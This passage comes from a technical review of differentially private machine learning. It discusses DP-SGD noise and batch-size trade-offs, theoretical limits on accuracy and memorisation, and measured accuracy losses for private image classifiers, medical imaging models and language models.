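This comparison holds σ fixed, so the two cases don't have the same ε. On the same dataset, each record is about 500 times as likely to be in a given large batch as in a given small one. Over the same number of steps, the larger batch size therefore gives a much higher ε, which means weaker privacy.

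More data can remove this penalty. For a given σ, δ and number of steps, ε depends on the share of the dataset in each batch. With 500 times as many records, the developer could use the larger batch at the original ε. The larger batch makes each update less noisy but takes more computation to process.

Larger batches can also help when the dataset and ε are fixed, but only up to a point. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (Ertan and van Dijk, 2026) uses an approximate formula from earlier work that relates privacy to σ, batch size and the number of steps. Under this formula, raising σ from 0.5 to 1 allows a batch about six times as large at the same privacy level, which cuts the noise in the averaged gradient by two thirds. Raising σ from 1 to 2 allows a batch 2.7 times as large, but cuts the remaining noise by only about a quarter.

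Batch size matters much more in differentially private training than in ordinary training. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* that, without privacy, many small steps do about as well as fewer large ones that process the same number of examples, up to a certain batch size. DP-SGD adds the same amount of noise to the summed gradients at every step, however few examples are in the batch.

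McKenna and colleagues therefore predict performance from the noise in the averaged gradient rather than from σ. They also found that, for a fixed amount of computation, the best model is usually at least ten times smaller with DP than without it. A smaller model leaves more computation for large batches and has fewer coordinates that need noise.

### The worst case for any private method

Clipping and noise are features of one algorithm, but *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (Bassily, Smith and Thakurta, 2014) studied how well any DP method can do on convex problems, such as linear regression and support vector machines. In these problems the loss is bowl-shaped, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor local minimum.

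They measured excess risk, which is how far the private model's training loss is above the lowest possible loss. Their results assume that each example's gradient is at most 1 long and that the parameters lie in a region of diameter 1. For n records and p parameters, the table shows the worst-case excess risk per record, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors:

| Type of loss | δ = 0 | Small positive δ |
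|---|---|---|
| Convex | p/(nε) | √p/(nε) |
| Strongly convex (curves upward in every direction) | p²/(n²ε²) | p/(n²ε²) |

In a convex problem with 10,000 parameters, 100,000 records and ε = 1, the excess risk is about 0.1 if δ = 0, but only about 0.001 if δ is small and positive. In the second case, halving ε doubles the excess risk, and doubling the number of records offsets the increase. A model with 100 times as many parameters needs ten times as many records to keep the same excess risk.

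With a billion parameters and 50,000 records, the formula gives 0.63. The largest possible excess risk on this scale is 1, so the bound guarantees very little.

No DP method can beat these rates in the worst case. With a small positive δ, a noisy form of gradient descent comes within logarithmic factors of them, so no other algorithm can do much better on the hardest convex problems. But Bassily and colleagues' version needs about n² steps to get that close, where n is the number of records, so 100,000 records would take about ten billion steps.

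Even without privacy, a model trained on a sample of n records can have an error of about 1/√n on new data. The error added by privacy, √p/(nε), falls below this once n exceeds p/ε², so with enough records most of the error comes from sampling.

### Why large models can do better than the worst case

The worst-case rates are pessimistic for models in which most parameter directions have little effect on the loss. The noise in the earlier example has a total length of 19C, but its standard deviation in any one direction is only 0.0006C. An update can therefore still make progress along the gradient, even though the noise also moves the parameters slightly in a billion other directions.

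The harm from those movements depends on how sharply the loss curves. If the loss is quadratic, with curvature λᵢ in direction i, the noise in one step raises the expected loss by

½η² × (σC/B)² × Σλᵢ

where η is the learning rate. Suppose the loss curves equally in 1,000 directions and is flat in all the others. The sum is then a million times smaller than if it curved that much in all billion directions. The noise does only as much harm as noise of length 0.02C would do in a model with 1,000 parameters.

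A large model can have a low *effective* dimension, and in that case adding parameters needn't make private training much harder. The worst-case results exclude this possibility because they use problems in which every dimension matters. Real networks probably fall between these two cases, so the number of parameters alone is a poor predictor of the loss of accuracy.

### Rare examples and memorisation

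Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, identifies another reason why DP can lower accuracy, which would remain even if training worked perfectly:

1. Each class contains many subpopulations, such as different bird species photographed from different angles. A few are common, but many are rare.
2. A model may be unable to classify a subpopulation reliably until it has seen an example of it.
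3. In a dataset of n examples, many subpopulations appear only once. Some make up about 1/n of all data, so learning that one label helps with future examples. Others are so rare that learning it hardly matters.
4. The learner can't tell from one example how common its subpopulation is. The most accurate strategy is to memorise all these labels, including some that turn out to be useless.

Here, memorisation means that a model is much more likely to give an example's correct label if the example was in its training data. Feldman proves that failing to learn the labels of these single examples raises the error rate by at least

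τ × number of single examples misclassified

where τ is the expected share of all data that comes from a subpopulation seen exactly once.

Suppose there are 50,000 examples and 50,000 subpopulations, with frequencies proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Then τ is about 0.47/50,000, and about 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulation. If there are ten equally likely classes and the model can only guess the labels of those examples, it gets 90% of them wrong. Its error rate is then about 0.47 × 17% × 90% ≈ 7 points higher than the best achievable rate of about 15%.

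DP limits memorisation because the model can't depend too much on any one record. If the other records reveal nothing about an example's label, the chance that a private model gives the correct one is at most

e^ε × (chance of guessing it) + δ

With ten equally likely classes, this limit is about 27% at ε = 1 and reaches 100% at ε ≈ 2.3. With a thousand classes, it reaches 100% at ε ≈ 6.9. At ε = 8, DP therefore does not rule out memorisation in either case, although a model trained with DP-SGD may still fail to memorise.

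The accuracy loss also depends on the amount of training data. In another of Feldman's examples, with ten classes, 5,000 subpopulations and ε ≈ 1.8, limited memorisation lowers accuracy by about 1.5 points with 50,000 training examples and 3.5 points with 10,000. By the same reasoning, accuracy should fall more for rare groups.

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on ordinary image classifiers. They trained 2,000 networks, each on a random 70% of ImageNet, because retraining a network without each image in turn would have taken far too long. For each image, they compared the networks that had trained on it with those that hadn't.

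About 32% of the training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3, meaning that training on the image raised the chance of classifying it correctly by at least 30 percentage points. Removing these images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number of random images.

Feldman and Zhang also found 1,641 pairs in which a memorised training image raised accuracy on a particular test image by at least 15 percentage points. The pairs involved 1,462 test images, and 1,298 of these depended this strongly on only one training image. The two images in a pair usually looked alike, as the theory predicts.

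These results are good evidence that memorisation helps, but its effect on overall accuracy seems modest. The pairs involve only 2.9% of the test images, and removing almost a third of the training set lowered accuracy by 3.4 points. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain most of a large accuracy gap, such as the 51 points that Cyffers reports for ImageNet at ε = 8.

*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) tested the theory on language tasks, and the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) counts the results as further support. However, the survey cautions that theoretical results on the need for memorisation may not apply to typical datasets.

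### A minimum noise level for DP-SGD

The limits from Bassily and colleagues and from Feldman apply to any method that satisfies DP. Ertan and van Dijk prove a narrower result about DP-SGD and how researchers calculate its privacy.

The analysis covers one pass through a shuffled dataset, divided into M batches so that each record appears in exactly one. The attacker sees every noisy update and knows the sum of the clipped gradients in each batch, excluding that of the record in question. That record's clipped gradient has length C, the maximum allowed.

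The attacker can subtract everything they know from the updates and rescale the result to get M numbers. If the record wasn't in the dataset, all of them are random noise with a standard deviation of 1. If it was, one of them also has 1/σ added. The largest of M noise values is usually below √(2 ln M), so the record tends to stand out if 1/σ is larger than this. To prevent that, σ must satisfy

σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln M)

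Below this threshold, the attacker can keep the sum of the false alarm rate and the missed record rate to about ½ × (1 + 1/√(4π ln M)) or less. Random guessing gives a sum of 1. For CIFAR-10 with batches of 128, M is 390, the threshold is σ = 0.29, and the sum is at most about 0.56.

The threshold falls very slowly as datasets grow. With batches of 256, it is about 0.24 for ImageNet and 0.17 for a dataset of 5.8 billion image–text pairs. Picking each batch at random, as in Abadi and colleagues' version of DP-SGD, leaves the threshold unchanged but makes the attacker's guaranteed advantage over guessing about 37% smaller.

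Noise at the threshold is far from enough for strong privacy. On CIFAR-10, with batches of 128 and σ at the threshold, ε is at least 19.5 after one pass through the training data and 219 after 25. A developer aiming for ε = 8 already has to use more noise than the theorem requires, so in practice the theorem's requirement reduces accuracy little further.

A minimum σ also doesn't imply a minimum loss of accuracy, because the effect of the noise depends on batch size. The experiments by Ertan and van Dijk illustrate this. The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 after 25 passes, with σ at the threshold for each batch size:

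| Batch size B | σ | σ/B | Ordinary training | DP-SGD | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.29 | 0.0023 | 82.2% | 43.4% | −38.8 |
| 512 | 0.33 | 0.0006 | 79.5% | 61.9% | −17.6 |
| 1,024 | 0.36 | 0.0004 | 77.9% | 67.0% | −10.9 |
| 4,096 | 0.45 | 0.0001 | 54.5% | 48.3% | −6.2 |

The accuracy gap between private and ordinary training shrinks as batches grow, even though σ rises, because the noise in the averaged gradient falls. The largest batch still gives poor results because 25 passes through the data then include too few updates, which also hurts ordinary training. In a news classification test, a transformer with 40 million parameters was about as accurate with DP-SGD (87.8%) as without it (87.5%).

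The experiments probably overstate the losses at this noise level, because Ertan and van Dijk tuned the optimiser for ordinary training and kept the same settings for DP-SGD, changing only the clipping norm. A developer who also tuned the optimiser for DP-SGD would probably get better private models.

The theorem doesn't rule out accurate private training, and it doesn't show how the threshold changes over many passes. Ertan and van Dijk attribute the limit to the assumed attacker, not to DP-SGD. A real attacker may see only the finished model and know little about the other records. Assuming this weaker attacker might justify less noise, but the privacy guarantee could fail if the attacker knew more than expected. Standard DP avoids that risk by assuming nothing about what the attacker already knows.

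## How much accuracy do private image classifiers lose?

A standard network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with DP-SGD reaches about 56% accuracy at ε = 1, compared with more than 95% without privacy. If developers first pretrain the network on public photographs, its private accuracy rises to about 95%. Private training works less well on medical images, where models with the same kind of pretraining lose about 4 to 18 AUC points on average at ε = 1, depending on the study. Researchers disagree about whether photographs from the web should count as public.

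### CIFAR-10 without public data

Abadi and colleagues produced the earliest private results on CIFAR-10 in 2016, using a network pretrained on public data from CIFAR-100. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022), who critique public pretraining in *Position*, believe this was its first use in private learning.

In 2021, Tramèr and Boneh showed how far a model could get without it. They used a ScatterNet, which turns an image into a list of features using filters that come from a mathematical formula instead of from data. DP-SGD then only has to train a small classifier on those features. De, Berrada and colleagues (2022), in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, trained ordinary deep networks instead, and published both sets of results:

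| Model | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 3 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed features (Tramèr and Boneh) | 60.3% | 67.2% | 69.3% | – | about 71% |
| 40-layer network (De and colleagues) | 56.4% | 65.9% | 70.7% | 81.4% | over 95% |

At ε = 1, the fixed-feature model loses about 11 points of accuracy to privacy, and the deep network loses about 39. The fixed-feature model probably does better because it needs few updates to learn the task. But its accuracy can't get much beyond 70% under any privacy budget, and the deep network overtakes it at ε = 3.

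A later method has some of the advantages of both. *Differentially Private Image Classification by Learning Priors from Random Processes* (2023) pretrains a network on synthetic images that contain nobody's data. The network reached 72.3% accuracy at ε = 1, according to the comparison in *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (Bao and Bindschaedler, 2025).

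Private training from scratch does much worse on ImageNet. An early attempt got 6.9% accuracy at ε = 13.2, and De and colleagues raised this to 32.4% at ε = 8. Bao and Bindschaedler list 39.2% at the same budget, and Tramèr and colleagues cite 39.4%. The best unprotected model trained only on ImageNet scores at least 86.7%, about 47 points above the highest of these private results.

### What each technique adds

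De and colleagues started with a 40-layer network that scored 50.8% at ε = 8 and added five techniques in turn. They measured accuracy on 5,000 images held back from the training set.

| Technique added | Accuracy | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50.8% | – |
| Group normalisation | 66.3% | 15.5 |
| Batches of 4,096 instead of 256 | 70.0% | 3.7 |
| Weight standardisation | 71.2% | 1.2 |
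| Repeated augmentation | 78.4% | 7.2 |
| Weight averaging | 79.7% | 1.3 |

**Group normalisation** replaces batch normalisation, which most vision networks use to keep their internal values at a suitable scale. Batch normalisation rescales each image's values using averages over the whole batch, so one image can change the gradients of all the others, and clipping its own gradient no longer limits its influence. Group normalisation avoids this by averaging within each image. The gain is large partly because the baseline had no normalisation.

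**Large batches** reduce the noise in the averaged gradient. **Weight standardisation** rescales the weights of each filter, which helps networks train without batch normalisation.

**Repeated augmentation** restores a benefit that DP-SGD otherwise loses. In ordinary training, developers show the network one randomly cropped or flipped copy of an image at a time. With DP-SGD, this lowered accuracy, probably because the random changes made the gradients more variable. De and colleagues instead made K copies of each image and averaged their gradients before clipping:

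contribution of one image = clip to length C of [ (1/K) × Σ gradient of copy k ]

The image still contributes a gradient of length at most C, so the extra copies don't use up any privacy budget. Clipping each copy separately would let one image shift the sum by up to K times as much. The copies require more computation, and the best CIFAR-10 result used 32 of them per image.

**Weight averaging** keeps a running average of the network's parameters during training, which smooths out some of the noise. It doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, which already covers every intermediate version of the network.

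The amount of noise also needs tuning, because under a fixed privacy budget, more noise per step allows more steps. With batches of 4,096 at ε = 8, a smaller network did best at a noise multiplier of about 3, which allowed roughly 2,500 steps. De and colleagues tried many settings on the private data and didn't count these trials towards ε, so the full procedure reveals somewhat more about the data than the stated ε accounts for.

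### Starting from a public model

Pretraining on public data improves accuracy much more than any of these techniques. The developer trains a network on public images without privacy, then fine-tunes it on the private ones with DP-SGD. The ImageNet results with pretraining below come from De and colleagues and from Berrada, De and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*. They pretrained on JFT-4B, Google's internal collection of 4 billion labelled web images.

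| Test | Public pretraining | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | Same network, no privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 56.4% | 81.4% | over 95% |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 94.7% | 96.7% | – |
| ImageNet | None | – | 39.2% | – |
| ImageNet | JFT-4B, 255 million parameters | 84.4% | 86.7% | 88.5% |
| ImageNet | JFT-4B, 947 million parameters | 86.8% | 88.5% | 89.9% |

The gap on ImageNet shrinks to 1.4 points at ε = 8 and about 3 points at ε = 1. The smaller of the two networks still scores 77.6% at ε = 0.1.

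De and colleagues trained only the final layer of that network. The rest of the network acts as a fixed feature extractor, like a ScatterNet with far better features. Since those features never change, the developer can compute them once, which makes batches of 262,144 images practical.

### A benchmark with medical images

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet mostly show everyday objects, which few people would want to keep secret. Mokhtari and colleagues therefore built a benchmark around two medical datasets:

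- **EyePACS** has 35,126 training photographs of retinas, graded on a five-point scale for damage from diabetes.
- **CheXpert** has 224,316 chest X-rays from 64,540 patients, labelled for five conditions such as an enlarged heart.

The benchmark keeps CIFAR-10 and ImageNet only for training from scratch. It groups results by the public data used: none, ImageNet, the web collection LAION-2B, or "anything goes". Researchers report results at ε = 1, 3, 5 and 8, with δ set to the largest power of ten no greater than 1/N, where N is the number of training images. A public leaderboard records these settings and lets other researchers confirm that they have reproduced a result and checked its privacy proof.

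These are AUC scores for EyePACS, as percentages, so random guessing would score 50. "Small network" means a few trainable layers on top of fixed features, and ViT-G/14 is a large version of CLIP's image encoder.

| Public data | Model | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 5 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | ScatterNet + small network | 63.7 | 66.4 | 66.6 | 67.4 | 69.3 |
| None | Wide-ResNet from scratch | 55.5 | 56.5 | 57.1 | 57.7 | 62.0 |
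| ImageNet | Wide-ResNet, last layer only | 67.7 | 68.7 | 68.9 | 69.1 | 73.2 |
| ImageNet | Wide-ResNet, all layers | 69.3 | 79.2 | 79.8 | 80.8 | 83.6 |
| LAION-2B | ViT-G/14 + small network | 65.5 | 70.3 | 71.7 | 72.3 | 73.4 |
| ImageNet | Best non-private system | – | – | – | – | 95.1 |

Compared with the same network without privacy, the best private model loses 14.3 points of accuracy at ε = 1, 4.4 at ε = 3 and 2.8 at ε = 8. At ε = 8, it is still 14.3 points behind the best non-private system, but most of that gap is not due to privacy, since the same network without privacy is already 11.5 points behind.

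On CheXpert, the choice of model matters less at strict budgets:

| Public data | Model | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 5 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | ScatterNet + small network | 78.2 | 79.2 | 79.2 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| None | Wide-ResNet from scratch | 76.9 | 77.8 | 77.9 | 78.7 | 87.3 |
| ImageNet | Wide-ResNet, last layer only | 75.0 | 75.3 | 75.3 | 75.5 | 75.9 |
| ImageNet | Wide-ResNet, all layers | 78.5 | 79.4 | 81.0 | 82.6 | 87.6 |
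| LAION-2B | ViT-G/14 + small network | 80.6 | 81.8 | 82.3 | 82.3 | 82.3 |
| ImageNet-21K | Berrada and colleagues | 86.3 | – | – | 89.2 | – |
| ImageNet | Best non-private system | – | – | – | – | 93.7 |

A small accuracy loss can be misleading when the model's non-private accuracy is also low. ViT-G/14 loses no accuracy at ε = 8, but only because its fixed features limit it to 82.3% with or without privacy. The fully trained Wide-ResNet loses 5 points at ε = 8 and still scores slightly higher than ViT-G/14.

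The privacy guarantee is also weaker than it may sound, because it covers one image at a time and CheXpert has about 3.5 X-rays per patient.

### Do the CIFAR-10 techniques carry over?

Mokhtari and colleagues also tried De and colleagues' five techniques in the same order at ε = 3, dropping any that didn't help before adding the next. The results for a ScatterNet with a small network on top were:

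| Technique added | CIFAR-10 (accuracy) | EyePACS (AUC) | CheXpert (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 55.2 | 57.1 | 79.2 |
| Best normalisation | 68.3 | 66.4 | 81.0 |
| Larger batches | 66.5 | 66.2 | 81.5 |
| Weight standardisation | 69.0 | 65.8 | 82.1 |
| Repeated augmentation | 69.2 | 65.7 | 81.4 |
| Weight averaging | 68.1 | 66.7 | 82.2 |

Normalisation helped on all three datasets. After that, none of the four remaining techniques changed the EyePACS score by more than about a point, and three lowered it slightly. With one of the CLIP encoders, larger batches reduced the EyePACS score from 73.0 to 68.5.

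Mokhtari and colleagues conclude that progress on CIFAR-10 doesn't transfer to medical images. The type of model may explain this as much as the type of image, because Mokhtari and colleagues ran these tests on fixed features, while De and colleagues trained whole networks. Larger batches and weight averaging also failed to help the ScatterNet on CIFAR-10. In addition, Mokhtari and colleagues kept the number of passes through the data constant, so larger batches meant fewer updates. When they allowed more passes, larger batches did help a ScatterNet on EyePACS.

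Bao and Bindschaedler reproduced the published results of all 11 private-training techniques they tested, but only seven fully kept their advantage on other datasets or networks. Those that didn't often came from papers with few test tasks or a single training run, and the noise in DP-SGD makes a lucky run more likely.

Mokhtari and colleagues compare ViT-G/14's 99.75% "zero-shot accuracy" on CIFAR-10 with AUC scores of 59.1 on CheXpert and 50.7 on EyePACS, but the 99.75 is almost certainly an AUC score too. (Zero-shot means that the model hasn't trained on any images from the dataset.) Their tables contain entries such as "99.75 (94.57)" for CLIP models trained on CIFAR-10 at ε = 3. The second number is almost certainly the accuracy, since 99.75% would beat the best reported accuracy on CIFAR-10, about 99%. If so, the contrast with medical images still holds, because all three numbers are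 AUC scores. Their other comparison is not valid, because it compares a Wide-ResNet's 94.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with its AUC on the medical datasets.

### Is web data public?

Tramèr and colleagues object to calling a model private when only its fine-tuning data has any protection. In their hypothetical example, a company fine-tunes the language model GPT-2 on its users' messages at ε = 0.1. A man types his name, and the model completes his phone number, which the real GPT-2 did memorise from a web page during pretraining. The company can truthfully say it kept its promise, because the number wasn't in the messages it promised to protect.

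People may have posted such information for only one purpose, or may not have posted it themselves. GPT-2's training data also included a transcript of private conversations whose participants probably didn't know anyone had recorded them.

Tramèr and colleagues argue that training on already published data can add to the harm of publishing it, because a model can spread information far beyond the obscure page where it first appeared, much as someone can do harm by collecting scattered personal details in one place. They doubt that explaining the guarantee better would help, since people already struggle to understand DP when it covers all the data. They suggest pretraining on carefully selected data, on data whose owners have consented, or with DP.

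They also point out that the best private image models are too large for most personal devices, so people may have to send their own images to a company's servers to use one.

### The zero-shot baseline

Tramèr and colleagues also object that the tests are too easy. Every class in CIFAR-10 is also a class in ImageNet, so a network pretrained on ImageNet has learned to recognise cats and aeroplanes before it sees any private data. The JFT experiments are stranger still, because they use Google's proprietary dataset as the public data and ImageNet, which anyone can download, as the private data.

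Zero-shot models can score higher than privately fine-tuned ones. CLIP gets 96.2% on CIFAR-10 without training on it, which amounts to ε = 0 for that dataset, while De and colleagues got 94.7% at ε = 1. Another zero-shot model scores 85.7% on ImageNet, compared with De and colleagues' 84.4% at ε = 1. These models had different pretraining data, so the comparisons don't prove that private fine-tuning was useless, but they do show that a high score alone is weak evidence that private learning works well.

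The zero-shot score of the same pretrained model is therefore a useful lower reference, and its score after ordinary fine-tuning is the upper one. Together they give the share of the possible improvement that survives privacy:

share kept = (private score − zero-shot score) / (non-private score − zero-shot score)

On CheXpert, ViT-G/14 has an AUC of 59.1 zero-shot, 80.6 after private training at ε = 1 and 82.3 after training without privacy, so the private model keeps about 93% of the improvement over zero-shot. On EyePACS, it keeps about 65% at ε = 1 and 95% at ε = 8. Private training clearly improved the model on both datasets, but a CIFAR-10 score of 95% is not enough to show such an improvement.

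A model with a good zero-shot score still won't suit every user. Mokhtari and colleagues note that legal or ethical reasons might prevent a hospital, for instance, from using a model trained on unfiltered web data.

### Does public pretraining help on unfamiliar images?

Supporters of public pretraining argue that the public images needn't resemble the private ones. *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023), a survey, notes that the public images can come from a different source and don't need labels. The best evidence comes from Berrada and colleagues, who pretrained a network on ImageNet-21K, a set of 14 million ordinary photographs, and fine-tuned it on chest X-rays. On CheXpert, its AUC was 86.3 at ε = 1 and 89.2 at ε = 8, compared with 90.0 without privacy. On MIMIC-CXR, another set of chest X-rays, the figures were 76.4, 79.5 and 81.1.

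Tramèr and colleagues accept this as evidence that pretraining can help in specialised fields, but point out that Berrada and colleagues didn't train a private model from scratch for comparison. Mokhtari and colleagues' best result on CheXpert without public data, 78.2 at ε = 1, offers a partial comparison. It is 8 points lower than Berrada and colleagues' result, though the networks also differ.

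In *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026) made this comparison directly by training the same network from five starting points on 591,884 chest X-rays from five datasets. The table gives the average AUC across the five datasets.

| Starting point | ε ≤ 1 | ε ≤ 9 | No privacy | Loss at ε ≤ 1 (points) |
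|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 52.1 | 52.9 | 63.9 | 11.8 |
| ImageNet, with labels | 66.8 | 72.6 | 84.6 | 17.8 |
| 1.7 billion web images, no labels | 73.2 | 75.4 | 85.7 | 12.5 |
| MIMIC-CXR, with labels | 82.1 | 83.0 | 87.1 | 5.1 |
| MIMIC-CXR, with labels and DP | 77.2 | 77.9 | 84.4 | 7.3 |

Without privacy, the four pretrained networks score within 3 points of each other. At ε ≤ 1, the network pretrained on chest X-rays leads the one pretrained on ImageNet by 15 points. A network already trained on X-rays has less to learn from noisy gradients. The gap is largest on the smallest dataset, which has 12,000 training images, where the scores are 90.5 and 59.4.

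But MIMIC-CXR consists of patients' X-rays, which need privacy protection themselves, so Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues also pretrained on it with DP. This lowered the average by about 5 points at ε ≤ 1, but it was still 4 points higher than with pretraining on 1.7 billion web images. For medical images, private pretraining on a modest relevant dataset can therefore work better than non-private pretraining on a huge irrelevant one. The advantage may partly come from the labels, since the network had already learned to diagnose chest X-rays during pretraining.

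The loss from private training after pretraining on ordinary photographs differs widely across the three studies. On CheXpert at ε = 1, the loss compared with the same network without privacy is 3.6 points for Berrada and colleagues, 9.2 for Mokhtari and colleagues and 14.6 for Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues. The studies used different networks, test images and amounts of pretraining data. Their results vary too much for any one figure to represent the loss in medical imaging generally.

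### Protecting the images but not the labels

In July 2026, a new method reached 83.0% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 without any pretraining, and 88.2% at ε = 4. Rao, Hawkins and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, leave the gradients alone and add randomness to the network's predictions during training:

1. The network outputs a probability for each class. Call this list p.
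2. The method replaces p with a random list of probabilities from the distribution Dirichlet(c·p + α). The smaller c is, the less the random list depends on p.
3. It computes the loss from the random list and the correct label, then updates the network as usual, without clipping or added noise.

The experiments use α = 3, and c must be smaller than α. With ten classes, even when the network is certain of its answer, that answer's probability falls to 18% or less on average. Training still works because the average gradient for each image keeps its direction and only becomes shorter, which a higher learning rate can offset.

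The guarantee doesn't cover labels, so it is weaker than that of DP-SGD, which protects the image and its label together. Rao and colleagues use every correct label without noise, so they can at best limit what the model reveals about the image that goes with a known label. That may be enough when the labels are already public, as they argue some credit ratings are, but not when the label is a patient's diagnosis.

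The proof also seems to have a gap. It treats everything after step 2 as post-processing, but computing the gradient uses the private images again. In a one-layer classifier, the gradient for each class's weights is the image itself multiplied by a number, and the randomness affects only the number. Suppose one training image has a bright pixel in a corner where all the others are black. The weights for that pixel will change only if that image was in the training set, so someone who sees the updates can tell whether it was. At least some of the experiments also use batch normalisation, which lets one image affect the predictions for others in ways the proof doesn't account for.

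Until someone closes this gap, the 83.0% shouldn't be compared with DP-SGD's 56.4% or the 72.3% from random-process pretraining, even in applications with public labels.

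## How much do language models lose under private training?

As with images, developers can use DP-SGD just to fine-tune a publicly pretrained language model (private fine-tuning), or use it from the start so that the privacy guarantee covers all the training text (private pretraining).

Private fine-tuning can have little effect on accuracy when a task needs only what the model already knows, but it can prevent the model from learning almost any new facts. Private pretraining lowers accuracy more. VaultGemma, a privately trained model with a billion parameters, scores 3 to 29 points lower than an ordinary model of the same size on seven benchmarks.

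### Fine-tuning a public model

In 2021, two groups (Li, Tramèr and colleagues, and Yu, Naik and colleagues) separately found that pretrained language models could be fine-tuned privately with only small losses. McKenna and colleagues cite both papers for the view that private fine-tuning often gives the best balance of privacy and performance in practice. As with image classifiers, the privacy guarantee doesn't cover the pretraining data.

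Results from 2026 are mixed. *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models* (2026) reports 93.1% accuracy at ε = 3 on SST-2, a test of classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. But *DP-SelFT* (2026), which proposes a method for choosing the parts of a model to fine-tune, describes the gap between private and ordinary fine-tuning as "substantial".

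*What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) tested two small models on medical and biology questions after fine-tuning them on clinical text. GPT-2's accuracy was between 7% and 33% lower after private fine-tuning than after ordinary fine-tuning. Qwen3-0.6B scored higher on all four tests before fine-tuning than after either kind, so comparing only the two fine-tuned versions would miss most of its accuracy loss.

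As on CIFAR-10, high scores can mislead because a pretrained model may already be able to do the task. *ContinuousBench* (Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by asking about facts that the model couldn't have seen in pretraining. Some are about invented creatures in a fictional world called Geminon, and others come from news published after the model's pretraining. Each fact appeared in roughly 200 or more of about 200,000 training records, so learning it didn't depend on any one record.

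The main experiment measured private training indirectly. A model trained with DP-SGD wrote synthetic text, and a fresh copy of the original model then trained on that text. These are the shares of questions that Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model, answered correctly:

| Training text | Geminon | News |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 14.1% |
| Original records, no privacy | 96.4% | 70.4% |
| Synthetic, no privacy | 92.5% | 65.5% |
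| Synthetic, ε = 100 | 13.7% | 20.6% |
| Synthetic, ε = 10 | 3.9% | 5.8% |

At ε = 10, the model answered fewer news questions correctly than it had before training. Training on the original records with DP-SGD worked only slightly better than training on synthetic text, so most of the loss comes from private training itself.

The privacy guarantee doesn't require such a large loss. If ε = 10 limits the effect of one record, the corresponding limit for 200 records is ε = 2,000, which permits almost any amount of learning. The loss therefore comes from DP-SGD itself. Liu and colleagues suggest that clipping may be responsible, though they did not test its effect separately from that of the noise. Names and numbers are hard to predict, so records that contain them tend to have large gradients, which clipping shrinks the most.

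Choosing better public data can recover some performance. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) describes a differentially private method for choosing the mix of public text used in pretraining. For a 355-million-parameter GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Enron emails at ε = 1, the method lowered perplexity by about 13% compared with an even mix of sources.

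### Scaling laws for private pretraining

A scaling law predicts a model's loss from quantities such as its size and the amount of computation used to train it. McKenna and colleagues derived one for private training from BERT models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters, which learned to fill in hidden words. Its central quantity is

noise-batch ratio = σ/B

With a clipping norm of 1, this ratio is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate of the averaged gradient. The researchers trained models at 18 ratios and also without noise, using batches of 1,024, and recorded how the loss fell over 128,000 steps.

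Predicting the loss for a new training plan starts with a privacy accountant, which computes the σ required by the plan's ε, batch size, number of steps and number of records. Dividing σ by the batch size gives the noise-to-batch ratio. The predicted loss is the one measured for that ratio, model size and number of steps, interpolated between runs where necessary. The same experiments can therefore cover many privacy budgets and batch sizes.

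The amount of computation is roughly

6 × M × B × S × T

where M is the number of parameters, S the number of tokens per record and T the number of steps. With fixed computation, a model a tenth of the size allows batches ten times as large. If σ changes little, this cuts the noise-batch ratio by almost 90%, which is why the best private model is smaller and uses larger batches than an ordinary one.

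One of their configurations is for 10 million records of 512 tokens each, at ε = 4:

- 49 million parameters
- batches of 220,000 records
- 11,000 steps
- 3.8 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations

The private model processes about 26,000 tokens per parameter, while a common rule for ordinary training is to use about 20. With the same computation, that rule gives a model with about 1.8 billion parameters, roughly 36 times as many as the private model has.

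The next table shows the predicted loss when there is enough computation that adding more would hardly help.

| Records | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 16 | ε = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5.89 | 4.62 | 3.61 | 2.82 |
| 10 million | 3.73 | 2.81 | 2.15 | 1.66 |
| 100 million | 2.26 | 1.66 | 1.32 | 1.23 |

Having ten times as many records makes up for lowering ε from 64 to 4, but only with more computation. At ε = 4, going from 10 million to 100 million records raises the useful amount of computation more than a hundredfold. Increasing the data, the computation or ε alone brings diminishing returns, while increasing them together keeps reducing the noise-batch ratio.

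Even very weak privacy changes the best way to train a language model. At ε = 1,000, which gives no meaningful formal protection against membership inference, the best number of tokens per parameter behaves more as it does at ε = 1 than in non-private training.

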